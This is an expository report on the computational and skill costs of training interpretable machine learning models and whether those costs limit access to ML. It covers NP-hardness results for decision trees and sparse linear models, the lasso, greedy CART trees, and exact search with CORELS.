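# The cost of training interpretable models and its effect on access to machine learning

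## Interpretability as a requirement on a model

Machine learning produces predictive rules from examples instead of having people write them by hand. A hospital might have ten thousand records of past patients, each marked with whether the patient came back within a month. A training program uses these records to produce a formula, called a model, that estimates the chance that a new patient will return. Some models are short enough to read aloud, but others contain millions of adjustable numbers (parameters), and no one can follow how they turn a patient's record into an estimate.

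An interpretable model is one whose decision process a given person can follow from the model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that criminal justice, healthcare and other fields where predictions seriously affect people's lives should use such models. This requirement limits which models training can produce, which can make training slower and require more skill. Many people believe that it also makes the resulting model less accurate. Whether these drawbacks keep people and small organisations out of machine learning depends a good deal on how "interpretable" is defined and which drawback is being considered.

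### Training as a search

Let H be the set of all models that a training program could return, such as every decision tree it can build from the columns of the hospital's table. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions in which each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. A model's training error is the fraction of the training examples it gets wrong. Training searches H for the model with the lowest training error, and statisticians call this search empirical risk minimisation. The real aim is few mistakes on new cases, but nobody can measure that at training time, so training error stands in for it.

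*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) models interpretable training as the program's search restricted to H_I, the subset of H whose members count as interpretable. If H holds decision trees, H_I might hold only the trees below a certain depth. If H holds neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, H_I might hold only the networks with no hidden layer between input and output, which are linear formulas. H_I need not have a simple mathematical description. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier counts as interpretable if a group of human annotators would consider the image regions that most influence its output to be sensible.

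Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best model in H_I cannot make fewer mistakes on new cases than the best model in H, though the two may tie.

This set-up is deliberately simple. Each model is either in H_I or not, with no degrees of interpretability and no disagreement between people. Whether a model is in H_I may depend on the task but not on the training examples. H contains models as they are written down, so one version of a rule can be in H_I while a more complicated version that makes the same predictions is not.

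In practice the limit is often a matter of degree. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a general recipe that allows for both a firm rule and a softer pressure:

minimise over H: average loss on the examples + C × interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint

"Loss" is any measure of error that suits the problem, and the number C sets how much error one would accept for a simpler model. Rudin uses a version in which the penalty is the model's size. If size means the number of leaves and C is 0.01, an extra leaf has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose one tree has 5 leaves and gets 20% of the examples wrong, while another has 12 leaves and gets 15% wrong. The small tree scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the large one 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27, so training returns the small tree despite its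 higher error.

### The usual constraints

An interpretability constraint limits training to models that someone judges interpretable. Most of the common constraints apply to tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with each column having its own meaning, such as age or income.

- Few features: a clerk types in 5 facts about a defendant instead of 130.
- Few leaves or rules: predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three; otherwise predict none.
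- Whole-number coefficients: add one point for two or more prior arrests and subtract one for an age of 40 or over.
- Additivity: a patient's risk is the sum of one curve for age and another for blood pressure.
- Monotonicity: the estimated risk of default never falls as the number of missed payments rises.
- Reasoning from named concepts: the model first scores an object in a picture as "small" and "round", and predicts "apple" from those scores alone.
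- Reasoning from past cases: the model prices a house by pointing to comparable houses and showing how it used their prices.

A model can satisfy several constraints at once. A scoring system, a kind of model that doctors used long before machine learning, has few features, is additive and uses small whole numbers, so a nurse can work it out on paper. Some constraints make a model easier to understand than others do. A model can be monotone in the number of missed payments but otherwise impossible to understand, so Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones.

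### Black boxes and explanations made afterwards

A black box is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts across the United States use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is a black box because it is secret. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it. A large neural network is a black box even when all its parameters are public, because it is too complicated to follow.

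Many organisations keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of its behaviour produced after training. This may be a simpler model that imitates the black box's predictions, a map of the pixels that mattered in an image, or a statement such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan". A person reading an interpretable model sees the calculation itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation only approximates it. Rudin argues that the approximation must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Her example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters fitted a linear approximation that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond what age and criminal history account for. This does not follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race, so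 an approximation can use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it.

Leblanc and Germain (2023), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, are less hostile to explanations and regard them as a complement to interpretable models. For example, a formula that adds ten years to a house's estimated age when the house has fewer than three bathrooms is easy to read, but someone has to compute separately whether that condition holds for half the houses in the data or for one in a hundred.

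The main difference relevant to cost between post-hoc explanation and an interpretability constraint is where training searches for a model. With post-hoc explanation, training can search all of H and the resulting model is explained afterwards, whereas an interpretability constraint restricts the search itself.

### Why no single definition exists

The right constraints vary with the domain. Limiting a model to a few features makes sense for a table of patient records but not for photographs, where a classifier that looked at only six pixels would give nobody any insight. Even with tables, a smaller model is not always clearer. Rudin and colleagues note that people resist very simple accounts of matters they know to be complex, and suggest that a lender might prefer several small models (one for length of credit, one for past defaults) feeding into a larger one. But a doctor who has to memorise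 the model needs it to be tiny.

Readers can also judge the same model differently. Leblanc and Germain imagine a model that predicts a city's weekly ice cream sales from the number of drownings. One reader sees at once that hot weather drives both and finds the model reasonable, while another reader, given the same formula, finds it absurd.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question. Its own answer defines interpretability relative to a reader who has a vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity for reasoning. A model is interpretable to that reader if it uses the concepts with the reader's meanings, if the concepts alone determine its output, and if it combines them in ways the reader can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement, even if each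 condition is clear.

Definitions of interpretability differ in how much they depend on the domain. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as independent of data and domain knowledge, and mainly a property of a model's form. On this view, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant takes. The definition still depends on the user, because the paper describes interpretability in terms of what a user can compute, approximate or describe.

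The notation H_I covers all these cases because it leaves the contents of the subset open, but the cost of interpretability depends on those contents. Limiting a decision tree to ten leaves and requiring a model to reason from named concepts are different restrictions, and there is no reason to expect them to cost the same. A claim that interpretability is expensive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which constraint is expensive, on what data and for whom.

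### Two costs that are easy to confuse

Accuracy loss is how much less accurate the best available interpretable model is than the best available model of any kind. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Training cost is the computing, staff time and data preparation needed to produce a model.

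An interpretable model can be harder to create without being less accurate, and the reverse is also possible. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) maintains that an interpretable model can very often come close to the best black box in accuracy, but that creating it can be much more complicated. A decision tree with only one question takes almost no effort to find, but it may predict badly.

Computing is only part of the cost of training. Rudin and colleagues give three reasons an interpretable model can be harder to create than a black box. The search may be computationally hard, depending on the constraint. A readable model also tends to expose faults in the data, and fixing them delays the project, though it improves the result. Finally, the people involved may not know at the start which definition of interpretability they want, and must work it out over several rounds with experts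 in the field. The last two problems take up skilled people's time, which a faster computer would do little to reduce.

### What democratisation means

People use "democratisation" at least as loosely as "interpretability". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguished four senses in which AI companies use the word.

Democratising use means making a technology easier for many people to use, as Stability AI claimed to do with its image generator. Democratising development means letting more people build the technology. Examples are tools that train a model without any programming, and the BigScience project, in which over a thousand volunteers produced a language model called BLOOM. Democratising profits means sharing the money more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, firms would make a binding commitment to give away part of any extremely large earnings.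 Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects influence over decisions about it, for instance through citizens' assemblies. In this scheme, checking a model from outside, which matters a great deal for interpretability, is one reason to widen development.

These aims can conflict, because a public with a real say might vote to restrict access to some systems, leaving fewer people able to build with them. Seger and colleagues think the moral force of the word "democratisation" comes from governance, and would prefer that people who only mean "available to everyone" said "broad accessibility". Ovadya, Redman and colleagues similarly argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) that democratising AI effectively requires democratic governance. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word to mean access. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found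 that 75% of the papers in the field that invoke democratisation give no goal for it, and that the rest chiefly aim for wider access and use, particularly without the need for expertise.

Democratisation, defined broadly enough to cover the whole debate, means that more people can build, use, benefit from or have a say over machine learning.

### The argument from training cost

With these terms, the case that an interpretability requirement restricts access runs as follows:

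1. Interpretability restricts the models that training may return.
2. The restriction makes training harder.
3. Harder training costs computing and skill.
4. Those costs exclude people.
5. So the requirement works against democratisation.

The literature clearly supports the first three steps. Leblanc and Germain state the first two in almost the same words. They write that interpretable models form a subset of all models, so enforcing interpretability constrains the training algorithm, and this "can make training harder". Their claim is weaker than step 2, which uses "makes" rather than "can make". Rudin also states the first two steps, and says that constrained problems are generally harder to solve than unconstrained ones. She supports step 3 as well, writing that interpretable models can take significant effort in computation and domain expertise.

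Step 4 comes partly from Rudin, who observes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. *Transparent AI* (2025) likewise lists tight budgets and skills gaps among the barriers organisations face. But the move from "this organisation cannot build an interpretable model" to "the requirement shuts this organisation out of machine learning" is an inference, and so is step 5. Leblanc and Germain do not discuss democratisation, and Rudin draws a very different conclusion from the same difficulties. She holds that where the stakes are high, the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed model.

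People often add to this argument a separate claim that interpretable models are less accurate. Leblanc and Germain trace that claim to two beliefs, that interpretability falls as complexity rises and that accuracy rises with complexity. They dispute both, and Rudin calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. None of the argument's five steps depends on the claim about accuracy. The argument concerns the expense of producing a model, which falls first on whoever wants to build one, whereas a loss of accuracy would affect the people who rely on the model's predictions, even if training it had cost nothing.

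## Why a restricted set of models can be harder to search

Step 2 of the argument from training cost can hold even though H_I is a subset of H, which leaves a program fewer models to consider. *Do Simpler Models Exist and How Can We Find Them?*, the abstract of a research talk, states that interpretability constraints shrink the set of models but can still make the search exponentially harder. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a falling rule list, a list of if-then rules in which the estimated risk must decrease from each rule to the next, so a doctor looking for the patients in most danger only has to read the top. This requirement excludes many possible lists but makes the best remaining list harder to find.

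In the street comparison, the searcher has to look at every candidate. Training programs mostly avoid this. There are infinitely many formulas like "price = a × floor area + b", but a program can calculate the best a and b from past sales without trying the others. The difficulty of a search depends on how many candidates the program can skip, and a restriction that removes some candidates may also stop the program from skipping the rest.

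### Slopes and jumps

The parameters of a linear formula or a neural network are numbers that a program can change by tiny amounts. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, calculates how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. It then changes all the parameters slightly to lower the error, and repeats. Even with a million parameters, each calculation gives a direction for the next step.

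This only works if the error changes smoothly, and the number of mistakes does not. Suppose a model gives each patient a score f(x) and predicts a return to hospital when the score is positive. For a patient who did return, scores of −2 and −1 are both wrong, so raising the score from −2 to −1 doesn't change the number of mistakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* describes the standard remedy, which is to minimise a smooth quantity that is never less than the number of mistakes. One such quantity is the sum of e^(−y·f(x)) over all patients, where y is +1 for those who returned and −1 for the rest. For this patient, the term drops from about 7.4 to 2.7 as the score rises from −2 to −1, so the search has a slope to follow even while the prediction is wrong.

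A decision tree has no such slope. There is no tree halfway between one whose first question is about age and one whose first question is about previous admissions. Changing the first question also changes which patients reach each question below it, so the best choices further down may change too. Numerical thresholds have a similar problem. Moving "over 50" to "over 51" has no effect on the training error unless some patient's age lies in between, and then the error can jump.

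A problem can be easy to solve even without a slope to follow. A route planner quickly finds the shortest way through a road network, although the routes are separate options with nothing halfway between them. Gradient descent does follow a slope, but it can still settle on a neural network that is not the best one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* lists the difficulty of training neural networks among its ten main points. The talk abstract's claim that an accurate neural network is much easier to create than an accurate and sparse tree compares finding any good model with finding a good model that is also small.

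### Counting the trees

Some arithmetic shows how quickly the candidates multiply. Suppose every feature is a yes/no question and there are p of them. A tree of depth 0 is a single leaf that predicts either yes or no, so there are two such trees. A tree of depth d has one of p questions at the top and a tree of depth d − 1 on each side. If T(d) is the number of trees, then:

T(0) = 2 and T(d) = p · T(d − 1)²

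With 10 features this gives:

- depth 1: 10 × 2² = 40 trees
- depth 2: 10 × 40² = 16,000 trees
- depth 3: 10 × 16,000² = 2.56 billion trees
- depth 4: about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ trees

A computer that could check a billion trees a second would check every tree of depth 3 in under three seconds, but depth 4 would take roughly 2,100 years. Doubling the number of features to 20 would multiply the depth-4 count by 32,768. Some of these trees repeat a question or make the same predictions as another tree, so there are fewer distinct rules than trees, but their number grows similarly.

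Without the depth limit, a tree can use all ten yes/no questions, which divide patients into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds, and give each kind its own leaf. A program can fill in every leaf with the most common outcome among the matching training examples in one pass through the data. No other model that uses these ten features can have a lower training error. The set of depth-10 trees includes every rule that a depth-4 tree can express, yet it is much easier to search. However, the resulting tree has 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to read, and many of the leaves would be based on one patient or none.

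The number of trees also overstates the work needed at depth 4. Once a program has fixed the top question, it can search for the best subtree separately for the patients who answer yes and those who answer no, so the work on the two sides adds instead of multiplying. With 10 features, a depth-4 search needs to consider only 20⁴ = 160,000 paths to a leaf, which a laptop can handle easily. Each extra level still multiplies the work by twice the number of features, and 100 features at depth 6 would mean 6.4 × 10¹³ paths. Whether a better method could avoid this growth is a question for complexity theory.

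### A short formula that is hard to find

Dziugaite and colleagues use a textbook example in which the requirement of readability is the whole source of the difficulty. The data consist of n yes/no facts about each case. The model must be a formula made of three groups of facts, with "and" inside each group and "or" between the groups. A hospital might predict a return for a patient who is:

(over 70 and living alone) or (diabetic and behind on check-ups) or (often admitted and without a carer)

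Anyone can follow this formula, but finding one like it can be hard, even when the data contain no errors and some formula of this kind fits them perfectly. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no program can find one in polynomial time unless RP = NP. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. NP is a large family of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and RP is the part of it that programs making random choices can solve in polynomial time with a small, one-sided chance of error. Most computer scientists expect that RP and NP differ, because NP includes many scheduling, packing and routing problems for which no one has found a fast method despite decades of trying.

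The difficulty disappears if the program may write its answer differently. Call the six facts in the hospital's formula a to f. Then

(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)

has the same meaning as

(a or c or e) and (a or c or f) and (a or d or e) and (a or d or f) and (b or c or e) and (b or c or f) and (b or d or e) and (b or d or f)

Each bracket in the long version takes one fact from each group. If a whole group is true, every bracket contains a true fact, so the long version is true. If all three groups fail, each has at least one false fact, and the bracket made of those three false facts is false. In general:

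A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ A₃ = ⋀ (u ∨ v ∨ w), over all u in A₁, v in A₂ and w in A₃

Here ∨ means "or" and ⋀ means "all of these are true".

Each of the three places in a bracket can hold any of the n facts or its opposite, so there are (2n)³ possible brackets, or 8,000 when n = 10. A program can start with all 8,000 joined by "and", go through the patients who returned, and delete every bracket that is false for any of them. The correct formula is true for all these patients, so the program keeps every bracket in it. The remaining formula therefore also rejects every patient who did not return. With 1,000 returning patients, this takes at most 8 million checks.

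Trying every three-group formula is far slower. A group can require each fact, require its opposite or ignore it, so there are 3ⁿ possible groups and (3ⁿ)³ possible formulas. That is about 2 × 10¹⁴ formulas for n = 10 and about 4 × 10²⁸ for n = 20. The number of possible brackets rises only from 8,000 to 64,000 over the same range.

The program saves computing, but its result is harder to read and it uses more data. By the bounds that Dziugaite and colleagues quote, the number of examples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to n for the short formulas and to n³ for the long ones. The program also cannot simply translate its result back into a three-group formula, because the surviving brackets may not correspond to one. And the method relies on clean data, because a single patient wrongly recorded as having returned can cause the program to delete a necessary bracket.

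### What the theorems about trees prove

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. For decision trees, people usually cite the NP-completeness proof in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976). That proof concerns a different problem from training a classifier, as Adler and Heeringa (2005) explain in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*. In Hyafil and Rivest's problem, the input is a set of items, such as diseases, and a set of yes/no tests. The aim is to build a tree that identifies an item with as few tests as possible on average. Each leaf must hold exactly one item, so no mistakes are allowed, and there are no labelled examples.

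The two problems also differ in how well a fast method can approximate the best answer. For the identification problem, Adler and Heeringa proved that always picking the test that divides the remaining items most evenly gives an average number of tests at most ln(n) + 1 times the minimum for n items. For 1,000 items, that factor is just under 8. They also report that no fast method can come this close to the smallest tree that fits a set of labelled examples, unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false.

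Theorems about labelled examples came later. The first shows that learning a tree of the smallest possible size from random examples is NP-hard. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, trace it to a 1988 paper by Pitt and Valiant, who credited an unpublished manuscript by Angluin. Koch and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard when the program can also get the correct label for any input. In their theorem, some tree with s leaves is correct everywhere, and the program has to return a tree with s leaves that is correct on all but a small fixed fraction of cases. An organisation that wants to turn its own accurate black box into a small tree can label as many inputs as it needs, so the hardness does not come from a shortage of data.

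The proof turns a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a tree-learning problem. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Koch and colleagues give each of the n points a yes/no feature and define a rule that is true when the features set to "yes" are exactly the two ends of a link. If the network has m links and its smallest cover has k points, every tree for this rule needs at least k + m leaves, and k + m + mn leaves are enough. These bounds are too far apart for the size of the smallest tree to determine k, so Koch and colleagues pad the rule to make k + m count many times and mn only once. A program that always found the smallest tree would therefore estimate k closely enough to solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

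Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) also proved in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that the task remains NP-hard even if the tree may be a hundred times the smallest size, or any other constant multiple, provided the permitted error is small enough. A faster method has existed since 1989, but its tree can be larger than the smallest one by much more than a constant factor, which defeats the purpose of asking for a readable model.

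These theorems cover trees whose size may grow with the number of features, but a person who wants an interpretable tree may insist on five or ten questions however many columns the table has. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) studies this case, where the task is to find a tree with at most s questions that makes at most t errors on the training data. It proves that, under a standard assumption about how fast certain logic puzzles can be solved, no method can keep the running time below the size of the data raised to a power that grows in proportion to s, even when the data is severely restricted. So a better program can improve on the 2p per level counted above, but with any program the exponent will still grow with s on some tables.

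As with the three-group formula, the difficulty depends largely on the form the answer must take. Koch and colleagues list polynomial-time methods that use queries to learn a rule expressible as a small tree, and these methods learn it well if they can return a polynomial or a layered logical formula instead of a tree.

### What the theorem about sparse formulas proves

Natarajan proved in 1995 that it is NP-hard to find the linear formula with the fewest features (non-zero coefficients) whose error stays within a chosen tolerance. *NP-hardness of ℓ₀ minimization problems* (2019) restates this result and credits Davis and co-authors with a proof for the version that fixes the number of non-zero coefficients and minimises the error, which statisticians call best subset selection. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10.

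Both proofs start from a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets, which asks whether some of the triples in a list cover every item exactly once. For example, the items might be the numbers 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. The puzzle can be written as a table with one row per item and one column per triple, with a 1 wherever the triple contains the item and a 0 everywhere else. The value to predict is 1 in every row. A linear formula that uses two columns can fit this table perfectly only if those two triples cover all six items without overlapping, as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} do. A program that could always find the sparsest perfect formula could therefore also solve the puzzle.

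The columns for {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6} are hard to choose between because they overlap, as age and number of past illnesses do in a real table. If no columns overlapped, a program could score each one separately and keep the best few.

### Restrictions that make training cheaper

Step 2 fails for several of the most common interpretable models. Linear regression is much more restricted than a neural network, and a program can train it by solving one set of equations. Bertsimas and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression*, give the equations for a version with a mild penalty on large coefficients:

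(XᵀX + I/γ) w = XᵀY

X is the table of features, Y the list of outcomes, w the coefficients, γ a number that controls the penalty, and I the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A table with 20 features needs 20 equations in 20 unknowns, however many rows it has. Limiting the number of features the model can use turns this calculation into an NP-hard problem.

Naive Bayes takes even less computation to train. It assumes that, among patients with the same outcome, the features are unrelated to each other. Training then consists of calculating shares, such as the share of returning patients who were diabetic and the share of other patients who were. Ten yes/no features require 20 such shares, plus the overall share of patients who returned.

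L1-penalised regression, or the lasso, is the most informative counterexample because it also produces sparse formulas. It limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, rather than the number that are non-zero, and this tends to push many coefficients to exactly zero. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, fitted the lasso to a table of 500 rows and 100 features at 100 penalty strengths, which took less than a hundredth of a second in total on an ordinary laptop.

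The difference in speed comes from the shape of the set of allowed models. Take two formulas, one with coefficients (2, 0) and one with (0, 2). Each uses one feature, but the formula halfway between them, (1, 1), uses two. Under a limit of one feature, a program therefore cannot move in a straight line from one formula to the other. If the limit is instead that the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 2, every formula on the line between them is allowed, including (1, 1). A set is convex if it contains the whole line between any two of its points. When the error is also convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, a program that keeps moving downhill inside the set will approach the best model and cannot get stuck at a worse one.

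Most of the usual constraints can be sorted by whether they keep the set of models convex, so that the average of any two models in the set is also in the set. Requiring a model to be additive keeps the set convex, as does requiring a curve never to fall. Requiring whole-number points does not, because the average of 1 point and 2 points is 1.5. Limits on the number of features, leaves or rules also make the set nonconvex. A nonconvex set can still be easy to search if it is small enough to list, like the 40 trees of depth 1. The search becomes hard when a constraint forces a choice among discrete structures, the number of structures grows exponentially, and the value of one part depends on which other parts the model contains.

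The lasso solves a different problem from best subset selection, and its formula is generally not the best one with the same number of features. Researchers disagree about whether this matters. Bertsimas and Van Parys object that the lasso tends to include irrelevant features, which makes the formula longer than it should be. Hastie and colleagues found in simulations that the lasso predicted better when the data were noisy, while best subset selection did better when the signal was strong. They concluded that the lasso should not be seen as a mere stand-in for a method that takes too long to run. Someone who just wants a short formula that predicts well may be able to avoid the hard problem of finding the best possible formula with, say, five features.

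### Worst cases and real tables

An NP-hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every possible input, assuming the usual conjectures hold, but the inputs people actually have may still be easy. The proofs above use tables constructed from networks and puzzles, unlike real data such as a hospital's records. Training a neural network to the lowest possible error is also NP-hard in general, even for some very small networks, yet people train them every day because they accept a good model without proof that it is the best.

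Best subset selection has become much easier to solve in practice, even though the theorem about its difficulty still holds. According to Hastie and colleagues, statisticians believed for many years that nobody could solve it for more than about 30 features. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, then found provably best subsets with general-purpose software for optimization problems with whole-number variables. They estimate that better algorithms and faster hardware together made solving such problems 200 billion times faster between 1990 and 2014. Hastie and colleagues describe problems with hundreds and even thousands of features as now within reach.

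Two years later, Bertsimas and Van Parys reported solving problems with more than 100,000 rows and features in seconds. They also found, unexpectedly, that more data made the problem easier. They generated tables from a known sparse formula plus noise and varied the number of rows. Above a certain number of rows, their program found exactly the right features almost at once. Below it, the running time grew in proportion to the number of possible subsets, and the best subset on the training data was no longer the true one. With few rows, many subsets fit about equally well, which plausibly makes it hard for the program to rule any of them out.

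Evidence from generated data is limited because the threshold rises with the noise, and real data can be very noisy. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the formulas that Bertsimas and Van Parys quote for idealised data place the threshold between about 45 and 145 rows when the noise has a variance of 1, and between about 200 and 276 rows when the variance is 20. Hastie and colleagues criticised the 2015 simulations for using unusually strong signals. In their experience, formulas rarely explain half the variation in noisy observational data, and a fifth may be more typical. A small clinic with a few hundred noisy records could well fall below the threshold, where the search is slow, while a national insurer probably would not.

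The difficulty of finding a good tree also depends heavily on the data. Koch and colleagues contrast their 2023 theorem with a method that learns small trees in almost polynomial time, provided it can request labels for inputs it chooses and every combination of feature values is equally common. Real tables don't meet the second condition, since older patients, for example, tend to have more past admissions, but they need not resemble the worst case either. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) analyses a method that is slowest when the tree forms a chain, with each question leading to at most one further question. It describes such trees as rare in experiments.

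The size of the table also matters, because the theorems describe how computing time grows, while any actual table has a fixed number of columns. With 20 yes/no features and four levels of questions, the simple method of treating each branch separately considers 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, paths, which a computer can search quickly despite the theorems. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best exact methods could handle thousands of rows and tens of yes/no features within about 10 minutes, given suitable limits on the size of the tree. But a column such as age or blood pressure can become dozens of yes/no questions, one for each possible threshold. A table that yields 300 such questions, searched to six levels, has about 5 × 10¹⁶ paths, and at that size the computing time depends on how much of the search a program can rule out in advance.

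## Training small decision trees and rule lists

The usual way to train a decision tree is greedy training, in which a program builds the tree one question at a time, choosing the best next question and never revising it. The best-known greedy program is CART, which Leo Breiman and three colleagues described in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. Exact search instead finds the best tree of a given kind on the training data and proves that none is better. It takes far more computation, and researchers have disputed for decades whether the result justifies it.

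### Greedy training

CART starts with all the training examples in one group.

1. If the group has reached the depth limit, or all its examples have the same outcome, CART makes it a leaf that predicts the most common outcome.
2. Otherwise CART tries every feature and every threshold, and picks the question that best separates the outcomes.
3. It divides the group by the answers and goes back to step 1 with each part.

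CART usually judges a question by the Gini impurity of the groups it produces. If a share p of the patients in a group returned to hospital, the group's impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². This is 0 when all the patients had the same outcome and 0.5 when they split evenly. CART picks the question that gives the lowest average impurity, weighting each group by its size.

Counting mistakes would be simpler than measuring impurity, but a greedy program that did so could miss useful questions. Suppose 20 of 100 patients returned, and a question splits the patients into two groups of 50, one with all 20 returning patients and one with none. The best prediction in both groups is still "no", so the number of mistakes stays at 20 and the question looks useless. The average impurity, however, falls from 0.32 to 0.24 because the returning patients are now all in one group.

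Greedy training is very fast. It takes about as long as sorting the data, according to *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a 1974 proof that a greedy tree can be arbitrarily larger than the best one.

### An example that defeats it

Suppose patients return to hospital if they take exactly one of two medicines, because the medicines help only when taken together and patients who take neither don't need them. Let x1 and x2 record whether a patient takes the first and the second medicine, so that the outcome is x1 XOR x2. A third column, x3, records a nurse's guess about whether the patient will return, which is right 60% of the time whatever the patient takes. There are 1,000 patients, 250 for each combination of medicines.

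| First question | Returned among "yes" | Returned among "no" | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.50 |
| x2 | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.50 |
| x3 | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.48 |

CART therefore splits on x3 first. Of the 500 patients whom the nurse expected to return, 300 did. Splitting this group on x1 gives two groups of 250, each with 150 returning patients, so the share is still 60%. Splitting on x2 also leaves the share unchanged, as does either split on the other side of the tree. With a limit of two levels, the greedy tree is right for 60% of patients. A tree of the same depth that splits on x1 and then x2 is right for all of them.

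With a third level, CART could split on both medicines below the nurse's guess. The tree would then classify everyone correctly, but with eight leaves where four are enough.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, proved that for any depth limit there are datasets on which greedy training does barely better than random guessing, while a method that looks one split further ahead classifies nearly every example correctly. In these datasets, one feature reverses the meaning of a group of others, and a separate group of decoy features is very slightly informative. The proof does not establish how often real datasets resemble these.

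### What exact search minimises

An exact program needs one number by which to compare whole trees. Babbar and colleagues use

score = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

with a limit on depth. This is the penalised objective from the start of the report, with λ in place of C.

In the medicine example, with λ = 0.01, the best tree scores 0 + 0.04 = 0.04, and a tree that uses only the nurse's guess scores 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. CART can apply a similar penalty after it has grown a large tree, by cutting off branches that reduce the error by less than the penalty for their extra leaves. But this pruning only removes questions from the bottom, so it cannot replace x3 at the top.

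### Discarding lists unseen

Exact programs mostly rely on branch and bound, which proves that whole families of models can be skipped. The method is easiest to follow for a rule list, a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list and proves that it is the best. CORELS produced the short list quoted earlier, which predicts a new arrest from age, sex and prior offences. Its score adds a penalty of λ for each rule instead of each leaf.

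One dataset covers 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and records whether each was charged with a new crime within two years. Thirteen yes/no features, used alone and in pairs, gave about 122 possible conditions. These conditions can form about 211 million lists of four rules and 25 billion lists of five.

CORELS builds lists from the top and remembers the best complete list it has found. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.30. CORELS now considers a pair of opening rules that apply to some of the people and misclassify 29% of everyone in the table. Rules added underneath cannot correct these mistakes, because the first matching rule has already decided those cases. So for any opening:

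share of all examples the opening gets wrong + λ × rules in the opening ≤ score of every list that begins with it

Here the left side is 0.29 + 0.02 = 0.31, which is already worse than 0.30. So CORELS can discard every list that begins with these two rules, including 14,280 lists of four rules and about 1.7 million lists of five, without evaluating any of them.

Several further arguments remove more lists:

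- Another rule costs at least λ. If an opening's bound is 0.295, any longer list scores at least 0.305, so CORELS need not extend it.
- Every rule in the best list must classify at least a share λ of the examples correctly, or the list would be better off without it.
- If two people have identical features and different outcomes, every list gets one of them wrong, so CORELS can add that mistake to the bound in advance.
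- Openings that contain the same conditions in a different order apply to the same people, so CORELS keeps only the most accurate order. Five conditions have 120 orders.

Angelino and colleagues report that they could not solve most problems of reasonable size without the last of these. With all of them, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about 10 minutes, on data with thousands of examples and up to hundreds of conditions. They timed it on a single processor thread of a server with 264 GB of memory, but say that nearly all the experiments would run comfortably on a laptop with 16 GB. The lists were about as accurate as COMPAS and at least as accurate as the trees built by CART and C4.5, a similar greedy program.

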